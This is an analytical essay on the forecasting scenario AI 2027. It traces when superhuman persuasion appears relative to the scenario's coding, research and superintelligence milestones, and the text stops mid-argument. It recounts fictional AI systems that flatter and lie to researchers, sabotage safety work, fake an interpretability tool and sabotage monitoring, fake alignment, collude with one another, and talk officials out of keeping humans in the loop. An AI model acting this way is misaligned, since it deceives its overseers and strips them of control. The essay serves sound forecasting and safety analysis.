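# Where superhuman persuasion falls in AI 2027's sequence of capability milestones

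## What is AI 2027, and which capability milestones does it name?

AI 2027 is a forecast about artificial intelligence in the form of a story. The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit, published it online on 3 April 2025. The story starts in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants and moves forward month by month. By December 2027, in the darker of its two endings, one American company has an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Along the way, AI 2027 gives dates for four levels of AI ability, which it calls milestones. Persuasion is not one of them, although AI systems that win over officials and committees strongly influence the outcome.

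Four people drafted AI 2027, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts in a livelier style. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research and founded an advocacy group. Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, forecast computing power and security.

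In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo posted a similar scenario that correctly predicted sweeping controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason by writing out their steps. Some of its other predictions were wrong. Kokotajlo had expected AI-generated propaganda to increase, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post for the new scenario, notes that it did not.

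### How the authors wrote it, and how literally to take it

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and working out what would happen next until the story reached an ending. That draft was then thrown away and the process repeated. AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people (the About page has looser counts, with hundreds of reviewers). Each exercise is a four-hour role-playing game for 8 to 14 people. It opens in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just automated coding and China has stolen a copy of the system. The AI Futures Project starts the game there because it considers this the last stretch of the story that comes anywhere near a robust prediction. Most of what AI systems achieve by persuasion in the story happens later.

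*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a best guess, aims for predictive accuracy, and recommends neither ending. At publication, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI of this kind, but their medians were later. A median is the date with even odds on either side, and it falls after the most likely year when a forecaster leaves a long tail of later possibilities. Lifland's median for the first milestone alone was 2030. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original forecasting model did. *AI 2027* also says that progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario.

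Lifland told Filan (2026), in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, that the AI 2027 team tried to write what it thought most likely on high-level questions, such as timelines, misalignment and government involvement, but had to fill in specifics that it knew were improbable. The particular goals it gave the AI systems, for instance, had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. A story that included only the most likely event each month would also leave out any drastic event with a 3% monthly chance, even though such an event has about a two-in-three chance of happening at least once in three years. The team therefore tried to keep the overall amount of strangeness realistic, and Lifland now thinks it included too little. He did not mention persuasion as one of the high-level questions, so its timing in the story probably deserves less weight than the dates of the milestones.

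### OpenBrain's strategy and the progress multiplier

AI 2027 centres on a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's models are named Agent-0 to Agent-5.

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), OpenBrain's strategy largely determines the order in which AI abilities arrive. The company concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, reasoning that each part of the research it automates makes the rest go faster, and that the fastest company will beat both its American rivals and China. Agent-1, which finishes its main training in late 2025, is therefore good at many things and great at helping with AI research. A note adds that Agent-1 is strong in these skills because OpenBrain prioritizes them and owns large codebases to train on, and because a computer can easily check whether code works. OpenBrain commits further to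 the same approach with Agent-2 in January 2027.

AI 2027 tracks the effect with a number called the AI R&D progress multiplier, which compares how fast a company improves its algorithms with AI help to how fast it would with human researchers alone. In early 2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, so one week of work with AI brings as much progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to run, so a model that writes code a hundred times faster does not give a multiplier of 100.

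The multiplier applies only to algorithms, meaning better ways of turning computing power into ability. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress in the authors' estimate, and the other half comes from using more computing power, which keeps growing at its ordinary pace. If the multiplier is $m$, overall progress therefore speeds up by roughly

$$\frac{m + 1}{2}$$

so that a multiplier of 10 makes AI as a whole advance about five times faster. The number is also a relative speed. Imagine that the cost of training a given model halves every year under human research, and that the multiplier jumps to 100. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five or ten times before the research ran into the same diminishing returns that human researchers would have met years later.

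In the scenario, the multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. It is the scenario's main measure of AI progress, and a model's skill with people raises it only as far as that skill speeds up research.

### The four milestones

The milestones mark stages in this automation of research, and only the last covers more than research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines them in full and estimates a multiplier for each. The dates below come from the race ending, in which OpenBrain does not slow down.

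| Milestone | Short definition | Date in the story | Model | Estimated multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies | March 2027 | Agent-3 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The same, for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 | Agent-4 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Vastly better than the best human researcher at AI research | November 2027 | Agent-5 | 250 |
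| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | Agent-5 | 2,000 |

To count as a superhuman coder, a system must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. Agent-3 comfortably meets this standard. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This raises the multiplier only to 4, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research become bottlenecks.

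AI 2027 dates the superhuman AI researcher milestone to August 2027, but it introduces Agent-4, which it calls "the Superhuman AI Researcher", in the September chapter. This difference doesn't affect the argument about persuasion. The multipliers suggest that OpenBrain reaches the milestone in August and that the story describes it a month later. OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 in August, the value that Kokotajlo and Lifland attach to this milestone, while Agent-4 is still in development. By the time the September chapter describes Agent-4 at work, the multiplier is 50.

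"Vastly better" also has a definition, which will matter for persuasion. Kokotajlo and Lifland require a superintelligent AI researcher to exceed the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher, measured in ratios. If the best researcher's work is worth $k$ times the median researcher's, the AI's must be worth $k^2$ times the best researcher's. If $k$ were 4, for example, the AI would be worth 16 top researchers, before counting its speed and its copies. Agent-5 meets this definition in November 2027, when each copy's lead over the best human AI researcher is twice that person's lead over a typical OpenBrain scientist.

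Artificial superintelligence extends that standard to every cognitive task, comparing the AI with the median and the best professionals in each field. Agent-5 in December is a slightly loose match, because Kokotajlo and colleagues don't describe it as far beyond top human geniuses in every field until mid-2028. They also note that for a short period some people are still better at a few niche skills.

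### The October 2027 fork

All four dates depend on whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, a decision it faces in the autumn of 2027. Its safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its developers intended. When they add random noise to copies of the model, its results on some safety research improve, which suggests that it had been secretly sabotaging that work. Probes of its internal activity also repeatedly detect thoughts of deception and takeover. In October, a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which has to make the decision. *AI 2027* has an ending for each choice, and the committee votes 6 to 4 in both.

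In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser across the company and the government. Agent-5 later makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and the system the two create kills almost everyone in 2030.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to reassess. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. They replace it with a line of models called Safer-1 to Safer-4, the first of which reasons in English that people can read. The safer design slows progress at first, since Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20 and Agent-4 had reached 70. By February 2028 Safer-3 is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and Safer-4 is superintelligent in April, about four months after Agent-5 is in the other branch.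 The few humans on the committee stay in control.

The authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for the most likely route from the same starting point to a future that people still control. Lifland told Filan that they also worried a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They tried for a while to write a safer version of the slowdown ending that did not rely on solving alignment in two or three months, but could not make the geopolitics believable.

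### Three meanings of AI persuasion

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, and in this scenario it includes lobbying and office politics as well as argument. A claim that AI will be "persuasive" can mean very different things, and the scenario's "Superpersuasion" appendix touches on three of them.

*Matching skilled humans* means persuading about as well as a competent professional. Kokotajlo and colleagues use the typical corporate lobbyist as their standard. An AI at this level could still have large effects because it can run in thousands of copies and never gets tired, but no single conversation with it would be unusual.

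*Superhuman persuasion* means outperforming the best human persuaders at a stated kind of task. The task must be stated because door-to-door canvassing and Washington lobbying take different skills, and a system might surpass the best humans at one years before the other. The appendix classes Agent-5 as superhuman at persuasion in politics and lobbying.

*Unlimited persuasion* is the power to convince anyone of anything. A stranger with this power could talk a loyal official into treason just by typing messages. AI 2027 treats it as uncertain whether even a superintelligence could do this to a typical person, and deliberately leaves it out of the plot.

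None of AI 2027's milestones names persuasion. The superhuman coder and both kinds of AI researcher are defined by research work, so a model could meet all three definitions and still be mediocre at persuasion. Artificial superintelligence does include persuasion implicitly, if persuading people counts as a cognitive task. Its formal definition would then require the AI to surpass the best professional persuader by twice the margin between the best and the median. Superhuman persuasion requires only a slight lead over the best, so it could arrive well before December 2027 without changing any date in the table. That would be consistent with the October 2023 prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence.

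## When does persuasive skill appear in the scenario?

Superhuman persuasion arrives late in AI 2027, in November 2027 in the race ending and February 2028 in the slowdown ending. In both endings, OpenBrain has already built an AI that outperforms its human researchers, and superintelligence is only a month or two away. Earlier chapters mention persuasion only as flattery, lying, a worry about the future and, once, a test result.

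These passages don't all deserve the same weight. In some, a model changes people's minds and the plot depends on it. In others, AI 2027 only mentions that a model did well in a test, or describes what it could do if someone let it.

### Before the fork

OpenBrain's models are sycophantic from the start. In late 2025, Agent-1 often tells researchers what they want to hear. By April 2027, a month after the superhuman coder milestone, Agent-3 is much better at this. It tells white lies to please its users and hides evidence of its failures. It also uses the statistical tricks of human scientists, such as trying many analyses and presenting only the most exciting one. Before its honesty training, it sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer as the training continues, but OpenBrain can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

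This counts as persuasion in a loose sense, since it changes what researchers believe about Agent-3's work. On political questions, though, Agent-3 hardly persuades at all, because it adjusts its position to suit the user. It repeats the typical view of news outlets and educated elites unless it knows the user disagrees, in which case it agrees with the user. When OpenBrain's staff ask about the AI race, the same flattery leads Agent-3 to give a measured answer that current safety methods seem to be working, so the company misses a chance to learn how misaligned its model is.

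In April, the safety team is already training probes of the model's internal activity on examples of bad behaviour. One example is trying to persuade humans to give the model more power, which Agent-5 does seven months later.

AI 2027 comes closest to stating Agent-3's level in its account of June. OpenBrain starts using the model for strategic decisions, including how to manage its relationship with the government. Staff are sceptical at first but defer to Agent-3 more as its short-term advice turns out well. Its flattery makes it less useful for decisions whose effects are hard to judge, and AI 2027 adds that it is "not yet superhuman". So three months after the superhuman coder milestone, OpenBrain's best model is still an ordinary strategic adviser by human standards, and it earns trust mainly through its track record.

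A smaller version, Agent-3-mini, goes on public sale in July. One American in ten, mostly young people, now considers an AI a close friend. Yet OpenBrain, which sells the best chatbot, has a net approval rating of −35 points, and nobody in the chapter uses the model to improve the company's public image.

In August, the month of the superhuman AI researcher milestone, defence officials begin to take seriously several dangers that were hypothetical a year earlier. AI could run better propaganda campaigns than intelligence agencies do, undermine nuclear deterrence, or leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattacks. The President, who is used to people flattering him and later turning on him, worries that the AIs might be doing the same. But no model has run a propaganda campaign yet, and the officials are extrapolating from the speed of progress in other areas.

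Hacking alarms the government much earlier. In February 2027 Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. This moves AI from fifth to second place on the administration's list of priorities. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander predicts that AI will scare people with hacking before it scares them with bioterrorism, partly because AI systems are improving especially quickly at coding. This is his own opinion, which the other authors don't necessarily share. The story is consistent with it, and propaganda becomes a serious worry about six months after hacking does.

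The first test result comes in October, when the *New York Times* article about the leaked memo cites evaluations of Agent-4 that show "off-the-charts bioweapons capabilities, persuasion abilities" and the ability to automate most white-collar jobs. It isn't clear whether "off-the-charts" describes the persuasion abilities or only the bioweapons ones. AI 2027 gives no score, doesn't describe the test, and doesn't compare Agent-4 with human persuaders. Agent-4 may well be superhuman at persuasion by October, but the article's description is too vague to establish it.

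Agent-4 also makes little visible use of its persuasive skill when it most needs to. When the Oversight Committee debates whether to stop using Agent-4, all the arguments it hears in the story come from people. Worried researchers argue for stopping, while other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that China is two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise. The same debate leads to opposite votes in the two endings.

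In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 tries to deceive the researchers questioning it and fails. Its isolated copies all claim that their research is too complicated for humans to understand, but the researchers are experts in that field and keep asking for details until the copies contradict one another. Suspicious experts are harder to fool than most audiences, and the copies can't agree on a story beforehand. Still, whatever skill the evaluations measured was not enough to convince them.

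### The race ending

In the race ending's November 2027 chapter, "Superhuman Politicking", Agent-5 has just reached the superintelligent AI researcher milestone and is far better at office politics than any group of humans. This is a stronger claim than superhuman persuasion, which would only require Agent-5 to outperform the best individual. Agent-5 gets this skill from its general intelligence, its speed at learning, and its access to the company's internal messages.

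Agent-5 gains more autonomy by controlling what the Oversight Committee sees. It works out what evidence would make the committee stop the project or trust Agent-5, then keeps the first kind from appearing and quickly produces polished examples of the second. In an example from a note in AI 2027, Agent-5 builds a fake interpretability tool, which supposedly shows what a model is thinking. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless, and anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

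Teams of Agent-5 copies then build prototypes to show what the model could do with more freedom. It could run power plants and data centres more efficiently, design profitable products, lobby the government for OpenBrain, and help the military win the arms race with China. The committee is delighted and gives Agent-5 more autonomy in all these areas. The committee keeps the monitoring system, but Agent-5 designed much of it and is trying to sabotage it.

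Much of this is forgery, which takes as much technical skill as skill with people. A human lobbyist with perfect judgement about the committee could not have built the fake tool. So the episode shows what persuasion can achieve when the persuader is also far ahead of its audience in research, and shows less about how well Agent-5 would do with words alone.

AI 2027 also says that this is not a particularly difficult persuasion task. The committee had already decided that things were probably fine, nothing bad had happened since, and China was close behind. (The scenario says the committee decided this "months ago", although it voted only in October.) Agent-5 has no visible role in the month's other big decision. China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, and OpenBrain's leaders talk the President out of accepting by asking why America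 should stop when it is winning.

In December, when the scenario reaches artificial superintelligence, direct access to Agent-5 expands to include powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders. Agent-5 appears on video calls as a charismatic avatar and is a much more engaging conversation partner than any human. Almost everyone with access spends hours a day talking to it, and officials who refuse lose ground to rivals who use it.

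Agent-5 uses this access to influence politics in small steps. It adjusts its advice to suit its own interests and trades favours. For instance, it tells an official that a senator is interested in a proposal and might support the official's agenda in return. A few critics notice that its advice seems to play down arguments for actions that would hurt it, but they can't prove anything, and others ignore them.

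Persuasion matters so much at this stage because Agent-5 has no army. AI 2027 suggests that Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup in December, but that people could probably still switch it off if they tried, so working through the existing political system is safer. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials "within a few months", which puts its hold over the government in early 2028, after the last milestone.

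By the middle of 2028 the authorities almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations. Even people who suspect it of scheming often soften after long conversations with it, because it seems so lovable and wise. The race ending describes this softening in one sentence, which is the closest it comes to showing Agent-5 win over hostile people by talking to them.

In the most consequential case, later that year, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using AI models to develop terrifying new weapons, including drones, hypersonic missiles and an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises weapons that can resist all of them within a few months. Senior officers are uncomfortable letting AI systems act without a person's approval, but they speed up Agent-5's deployment in the military anyway. In Beijing, Chinese AI systems make the same argument to their own government.

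From then on the AI systems need persuasion less and less. In 2029 they propose a peace deal in which both countries replace their AI with a jointly designed successor. Both governments agree, unaware that the successor will serve the AI systems' goals. By 2030 the successor controls government and media so completely that it easily gets permission to build factories in populated areas.

### The slowdown ending

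Persuasive skill appears later in the slowdown ending, where people put more effort into deciding who may use it. AI 2027 makes no claim about how persuasive Safer-1 or Safer-2 is. In November 2027, however, the Oversight Committee already fears that one of its members could use a superintelligent adviser to plot against the others, so it lets every member read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI.

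AI 2027 explains the fear in a box on power grabs in the same chapter. Someone who controlled superintelligent AI could get masterful advice on forming alliances, running campaigns and striking deals, and could deny that advice to political rivals. The AI could also give the rivals advice that seems helpful but secretly works against them. The result might be a democracy in name only, where AI systems manipulate public opinion so well that no one needs to fake elections. The box describes AI that OpenBrain has yet to build in this branch, so it doesn't show how persuasive the models in use at the time are.

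In the slowdown ending, the first claim of superhuman persuasion comes in February 2028 and concerns Safer-3. If a state gave it the necessary resources, it could easily surpass the best human organisations, such as the CIA, at mass influence campaigns, with campaigns that were cheaper, faster, more effective and harder to trace. AI 2027 mentions this alongside preliminary test results but doesn't describe a test of persuasion, and nobody in the story gives Safer-3 the resources. The claim is therefore about what the model could do, whereas the race ending's first claim of superhuman persuasion comes with a demonstration.

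OpenBrain's chief executive and the President use Safer-3 as an adviser, a role in which it is also superhuman. About 400,000 copies think at 75 times human speed, and at any moment they have reports ready on the 100 questions the user seems most likely to ask. When the two ask how to proceed, Safer-3 sets out three options: do nothing, race to defeat China, or make a deal. According to a note, Safer-3 sees some remaining risk of losing control of its successors and thinks it could reduce that risk by proceeding more cautiously. The President consults his advisers and the committee, and chooses to race. A superhuman persuader with strong views of its own could presumably have pushed him towards the deal, so either Safer-3 does not try or its skill has limits that AI 2027 doesn't mention.

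The committee faces the same problem at home in March, as the presidential primaries approach. Safer-3 could be the world's greatest campaign adviser, and the members support different candidates. Since they can all read the logs, none can secretly get its help. They agree to give both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because a whistleblower might expose anything less fair.

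Safer-4, the superintelligence that OpenBrain finishes in April, is much better than Einstein at physics and much better than Bismarck, the nineteenth-century German chancellor, at politics. AI 2027 gives no example of Safer-4 using this political skill in April.

In May, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4, still superhuman, with instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. A note in AI 2027 adds that the public doesn't know about the instructions. This is the clearest case in the slowdown ending of people deliberately using a superhuman model for mass persuasion, but it's hard to tell how well it works. Public opinion improves over the summer, and the Vice President goes from trailing badly in the presidential race to a five-point lead by September. AI 2027 attributes these changes to the government releasing more information, the arms build-up slowing, and America and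 China making peace, and doesn't mention the smaller model.

AI 2027 makes its clearest statement about persuasion in June, when it describes the AI systems of DeepCent, the story's leading Chinese AI company, as now "superhuman at everything, including persuasion". China's leaders did not fully trust the systems at first. By June the systems have spent some time advising the government and have produced a lot of convincing evidence that they are trustworthy, although DeepCent-2, the latest model, is completely misaligned.

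At a summit that month, Safer-4 advises some of the American delegates through earpieces. It strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned, and the Americans try to warn the Chinese leaders. The diplomats offer to prove it if China hands over the model, but the Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer a set of tests that Safer-4 has designed. The Chinese have older models run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The diplomats suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, but the talks make no progress.

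A superintelligence that is better at politics than Bismarck fails to convince its audience, even though it is telling the truth. DeepCent-2 has the leaders' trust and, if the diplomats are right, control over the tests. Agent-5 has similar advantages with the Oversight Committee in the race ending. In both endings, an AI system's standing with its audience seems to matter at least as much as its skill.

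By 2029, some people object to asking the latest model, Safer-∞, to guide humanity's future, because they think it could easily persuade everyone to share its vision. That ability would be close to unlimited persuasion, but AI 2027 presents it as these people's opinion, and Safer-∞ never persuades everyone in this way.

### How persuasion lines up with the milestones

The table covers both endings, and its fourth column gives the latest milestone reached by each date. *AI 2027* dates the milestones only for the race ending, so the slowdown rows use the scenario's descriptions of the models instead.

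| Date | Ending | Model | Latest milestone | Skill claimed | Tested or used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | Both | Agent-3 | SC | Flatters and lies better than earlier models | Used |
| June 2027 | Both | Agent-3 | SC | Advises on government relations, not yet superhuman | Used |
| August 2027 | Both | None | SAR | Might beat intelligence agencies at propaganda | Neither, a worry |
| October 2027 | Both | Agent-4 | SAR | Persuasion abilities, possibly "off-the-charts" | Tested |
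| November 2027 | Race | Agent-5 | SIAR | Better at office politics than any group of humans | Used |
| December 2027 | Race | Agent-5 | ASI | More engaging than any human, advises senior officials | Used |
| 2028 | Race | Agent-5 | ASI | Persuades the military to take humans out of the loop | Used |
| February 2028 | Slowdown | Safer-3 | Between SAR and ASI | Could surpass the CIA at mass influence | Not used |
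| March 2028 | Slowdown | Safer-3 | Between SAR and ASI | Could be the world's greatest campaign adviser | Both parties get equal access |
| April 2028 | Slowdown | Safer-4 | ASI | Much better than Bismarck at politics | Neither |
| May 2028 | Slowdown | Smaller Safer-4 | ASI | Superhuman, with secret orders to improve sentiment about AI | Used |
| June 2028 | Slowdown | DeepCent-2 | ASI | Superhuman at everything, including persuasion | Used |

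The website version of AI 2027 also has a dashboard that updates as the reader scrolls and rates politics separately from other skills. In December 2027, Agent-5 scores 4.0 for politics and 3.9 for forecasting, which makes it "wildly superhuman" at both. These scores fit the scenario's date for artificial superintelligence, but they are much higher than the plot requires, given how easy Agent-5's task with the committee was.

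The lags below assume that superhuman persuasion begins with Agent-5's office politics in one ending and with Safer-3's capacity for mass influence in the other.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| First superhuman persuasion | November 2027 | February 2028 |
| Time since superhuman coder | 8 months | 11 months |
| Time since superhuman AI researcher | 3 months | 6 months |
| Time until superintelligence | 1 month | 2 months |

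Persuasion appears at nearly the same relative point in both endings. In the race ending, it comes 8 months after the superhuman coder and one month before superintelligence. In the slowdown ending, it comes 11 months after the superhuman coder and two months before superintelligence. These figures are approximate because AI 2027 dates events only by month, so the one-month gap in the race ending could be anything from a few days to almost two months.

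The three-month difference between the endings seems to come from the slowdown. Safer-2 in January 2028 roughly matches Agent-4 in October 2027, and each branch takes about one month to get from that level to superhuman persuasion.

If Agent-4's leaked evaluations counted as a demonstration of superhuman persuasion, the date of that milestone would change to October 2027 in both endings, seven months after the superhuman coder. Superintelligence would follow after two months in the race ending and six months in the slowdown ending.

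Calendar time also gives a misleading picture of how close persuasion is to superintelligence, because research speeds up so much in between. Adding up the progress multipliers from March to October 2027 gives roughly 13 to 17 years of algorithmic progress at the human pace, depending on the values assumed for the months that the authors skip. At a superintelligent AI researcher's estimated multiplier of 250, the single month between Agent-5's office politics and artificial superintelligence would contain

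$$\frac{250}{12} \approx 21 \text{ years}$$

of progress, before allowing for diminishing returns. By the calendar, superhuman persuasion comes almost at the end of the sequence. Measured in research progress, it comes a little before the halfway point between the superhuman coder and superintelligence.

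## Does the scenario treat persuasion as a trained skill or a result of general ability?

AI 2027 treats persuasion mostly as a result of general ability. Nobody at OpenBrain sets out to build a persuasive model, and Agent-5 learns office politics more or less by itself. But from the start, OpenBrain's training rewards its models for making a good impression, so they get a lot of unplanned practice at one part of persuasion.

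If persuasion depends on training, it can arrive as soon as a company decides to train it, or stay mediocre for years if no company does. Persuasion that follows from general ability arrives when that ability does, whether or not anyone wants it.

### What OpenBrain trains its models to do

In AI 2027, OpenBrain deliberately trains its models to code and do AI research, because these skills speed up its own work and code is easy to check. The training environments that teach Agent-1 to write code and browse the web on its own also make it a good hacker as a side effect.

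Agent-2's training includes video games, coding challenges and research tasks. OpenBrain also pays people to record themselves solving long tasks, which takes about 20,000 full-time workers and $4 billion a year. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) gives a fuller list for Agent-3, as background to a discussion of what goals the model might develop. The list covers games, artificial maths and coding problems, computer-use tasks, logs of earlier versions doing AI research, and a small share of tasks that look more like chatbot conversations. About 95% of OpenBrain's research effort and experimental computing power goes into making the models better at these tasks.

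Neither list includes selling, negotiating or lobbying. Both are incomplete, so this is weak evidence on its own. The closest thing to training in dealing with colleagues is a curriculum that teaches the model to use Slack, the workplace messaging program, so that it fits into the company's workflow.

Research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running, is an example of a skill that OpenBrain badly wants but can't easily grade. It lags behind coding because feedback takes longer to arrive and there is less data. Once Agent-3 has automated coding, OpenBrain uses the model to build training environments for the model's weak skills. In one, a thousand copies of Agent-3 get a few hundred chips and some research challenges, and are scored on how impressive their progress is.

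By then the models can also judge fairly subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work. That matters because OpenBrain relies on a technique called iterated distillation and amplification. The model uses a lot of extra computing power to produce an unusually good answer, a new version learns to produce similar answers quickly, and the cycle repeats. The technique needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones, so early versions worked only on things like maths and code.

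OpenBrain could presumably train persuasion this way from March 2027, with AI judges scoring speeches or lobbying plans, but it never does so in the story. Winning over a committee would be at least as hard to grade as research taste, since the real result comes weeks later and there are few committees to practise on.

### How Agent-5 learns office politics

In November 2027, Agent-5 specializes in AI research. Nobody has explicitly trained it in other fields, but according to AI 2027 it can "teach itself quickly to exceed top human experts from easily available materials". One of these fields is office politics, which it can learn from the company's Slack messages and emails, a long record of who argued for what, who gave way, and what happened afterwards.

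The scenario's "Superpersuasion" appendix also explains Agent-5's success as a lobbyist, and much of the explanation is general intelligence and speed rather than persuasive technique. Being smarter and faster than people lets Agent-5 give better advice than any other lobbyist, react faster to events and predict them better. Officials listen to it largely because they benefit from doing so.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect many of the skills of a very good AI researcher to carry over to other fields, especially if some of its training environments teach general skills, though other abilities will lag by varying amounts. They measure further progress in units of the jump from the superhuman AI researcher to the superintelligent AI researcher. They roughly estimate that going from superintelligence in AI research to superintelligence in every cognitive task takes about half a jump, on top of a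 bit less than one jump to get far enough ahead of the whole field of AI research.

So half a jump has to cover law, medicine, poetry and persuasion together. The estimate is a guess, and AI 2027 acknowledges that its forecast relies on intuitive judgement. It gives no separate argument about social skills, which could easily develop later than other skills. Still, the estimate reflects the assumption that an AI that is good enough at research can gain the other skills fairly easily.

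Earlier in the story, Agent-3 also gains an ability by generalising. It can work alone for weeks, although it learned mostly on short puzzles and, as Kokotajlo notes, only a tiny part of its training consists of tasks that long.

### Training that rewards a good impression

The picture gets messier with flattery and lying, because here training does a lot of the work.

In late 2025, Agent-1 picks up several "drives", meaning tendencies that help it do well in training. One is to frame its results in the best possible light. A note in AI 2027 describes a real case of training producing this kind of behavior. Human raters wanted well-supported claims and gave higher scores to those that came with citations. Language models learned to add citations, and they made up sources when no suitable one existed.

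The problem gets worse as models improve. An overseer can usually tell whether a model has finished a task but often can't tell whether it is being honest, so helpfulness is easier to train than honesty. Kokotajlo adds that a model may get higher ratings if it interprets "always be honest" loosely, for example by allowing technically true but misleading statements. Agent-3 fits this pattern when it tells white lies and massages statistics.

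In an appendix on the models' psychology, the skill becomes a goal. While learning to carry out long tasks, Agent-3 finds that impressing and flattering people is useful for almost everything. At first it does this to be a more helpful assistant. But working through that justification every time uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it, and Agent-3 then tries to impress people as an end in itself.

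The team isn't very confident in this view. *AI Goals Forecast* includes a table of guesses about which goals would drive a model like Agent-3. One row covers goals that merely correlated with high scores in training, including broadly useful ones such as gaining knowledge or power. Kokotajlo and Lifland each give a 50% chance that such goals would be prominent, and Larsen gives 80%. They disagree more about whether high scores would themselves be a prominent goal, with Kokotajlo at 50%, Lifland at 20% and Larsen at 5%.

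A model trained this way certainly learns at least one form of persuasion, which is winning approval for its own work from a judge who doesn't have time to check everything. This is close to what Agent-5 does to the Oversight Committee, and I expect the authors saw the resemblance.

Agent-4 does not learn how to trade favours, hold a coalition together or get a hostile person to change sides. OpenBrain has also automated nearly all of the grading, so the judges are mostly other AI systems. Agent-4 knows exactly how to look good to Agent-3, but in the slowdown ending its stories fail when suspicious human experts question it.

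Agent-4's training includes something closer to real practice at persuasion. Its evaluators sometimes use debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. If copies of Agent-4 do the debating, they are learning to win arguments. The scenario mentions debate in one sentence and never connects it with the persuasion abilities in Agent-4's leaked evaluations.

### Alexander's argument from fast learning

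Scott Alexander gives the fullest argument for superhuman persuasion in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post in which he again speaks only for himself. He says the team argued about whether to include it and "ended up weakly predicting it's possible".

Alexander says persuasion is an ordinary human skill that some people have more of than others, probably because they need less data, in this case fewer conversations, to learn good social habits. A superintelligent AI could learn the same way. He thinks people who expect it to invent starships but be bad at conversation have been misled by old science fiction. He suggests picturing a very attractive face on a video call instead of a clunky robot.

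This is plausible, but fast learners still need something to learn from. Messages and books show how people reacted to what others said to them, but not how the same people would have reacted to a different approach, and finding that out means trying it on someone. Agent-5 could rehearse on simulated people, since language models learn to imitate many kinds of authors, but it would not discover the simulation's mistakes until a real person responded. Experimenting on the Oversight Committee is risky, because a clumsy attempt might get Agent-5 shut down.

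Similarly, the scenario's superhuman robot designers still need real-world experiments, though far fewer than human engineers would. Agent-4 needs about 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain to learn a given skill. OpenBrain can make up for that with more chips, but it can't make the people Agent-4 talks to respond any faster.

The shortage eases in December 2027, when officials start talking to Agent-5 for hours a day and its copies share a memory. If 2,000 people each talk to it for four hours a day, it gets 8,000 hours of conversation daily, as much as one person talking for four hours a day would get in about five and a half years. But by then Agent-5 has been better than any group of humans at office politics for a month, so its first success must come mainly from the archive and whatever it inherited from earlier models.

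### Alexander's argument from the bell curve

Alexander sees no reason for AI persuasion to stop at the human maximum. Even if it did, he argues, an AI could combine talents that no one person has, such as Bill Clinton's charm, Bismarck's statecraft and Steve Jobs's ability to inspire.

He compares Clinton with the sprinter Usain Bolt. Both are about six standard deviations above average, Clinton in charisma and Bolt in speed. If a law of nature limited runners to 15 miles per hour, many athletes would be bunched just under the limit and nobody would stand out. Bolt does stand out, which suggests that the record depends on how many people there are to set it. The physical limit on speed is about ten million times Bolt's, so it would be a strange coincidence if the limit on charisma were exactly at Clinton's level.

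As an argument against a ceiling at the best human, this is fairly good. It says much less about how far above the best human an AI could get. In a bell curve, the best of $N$ people should be roughly at the point $z$ where

$$P(Z > z) = \frac{1}{N}$$

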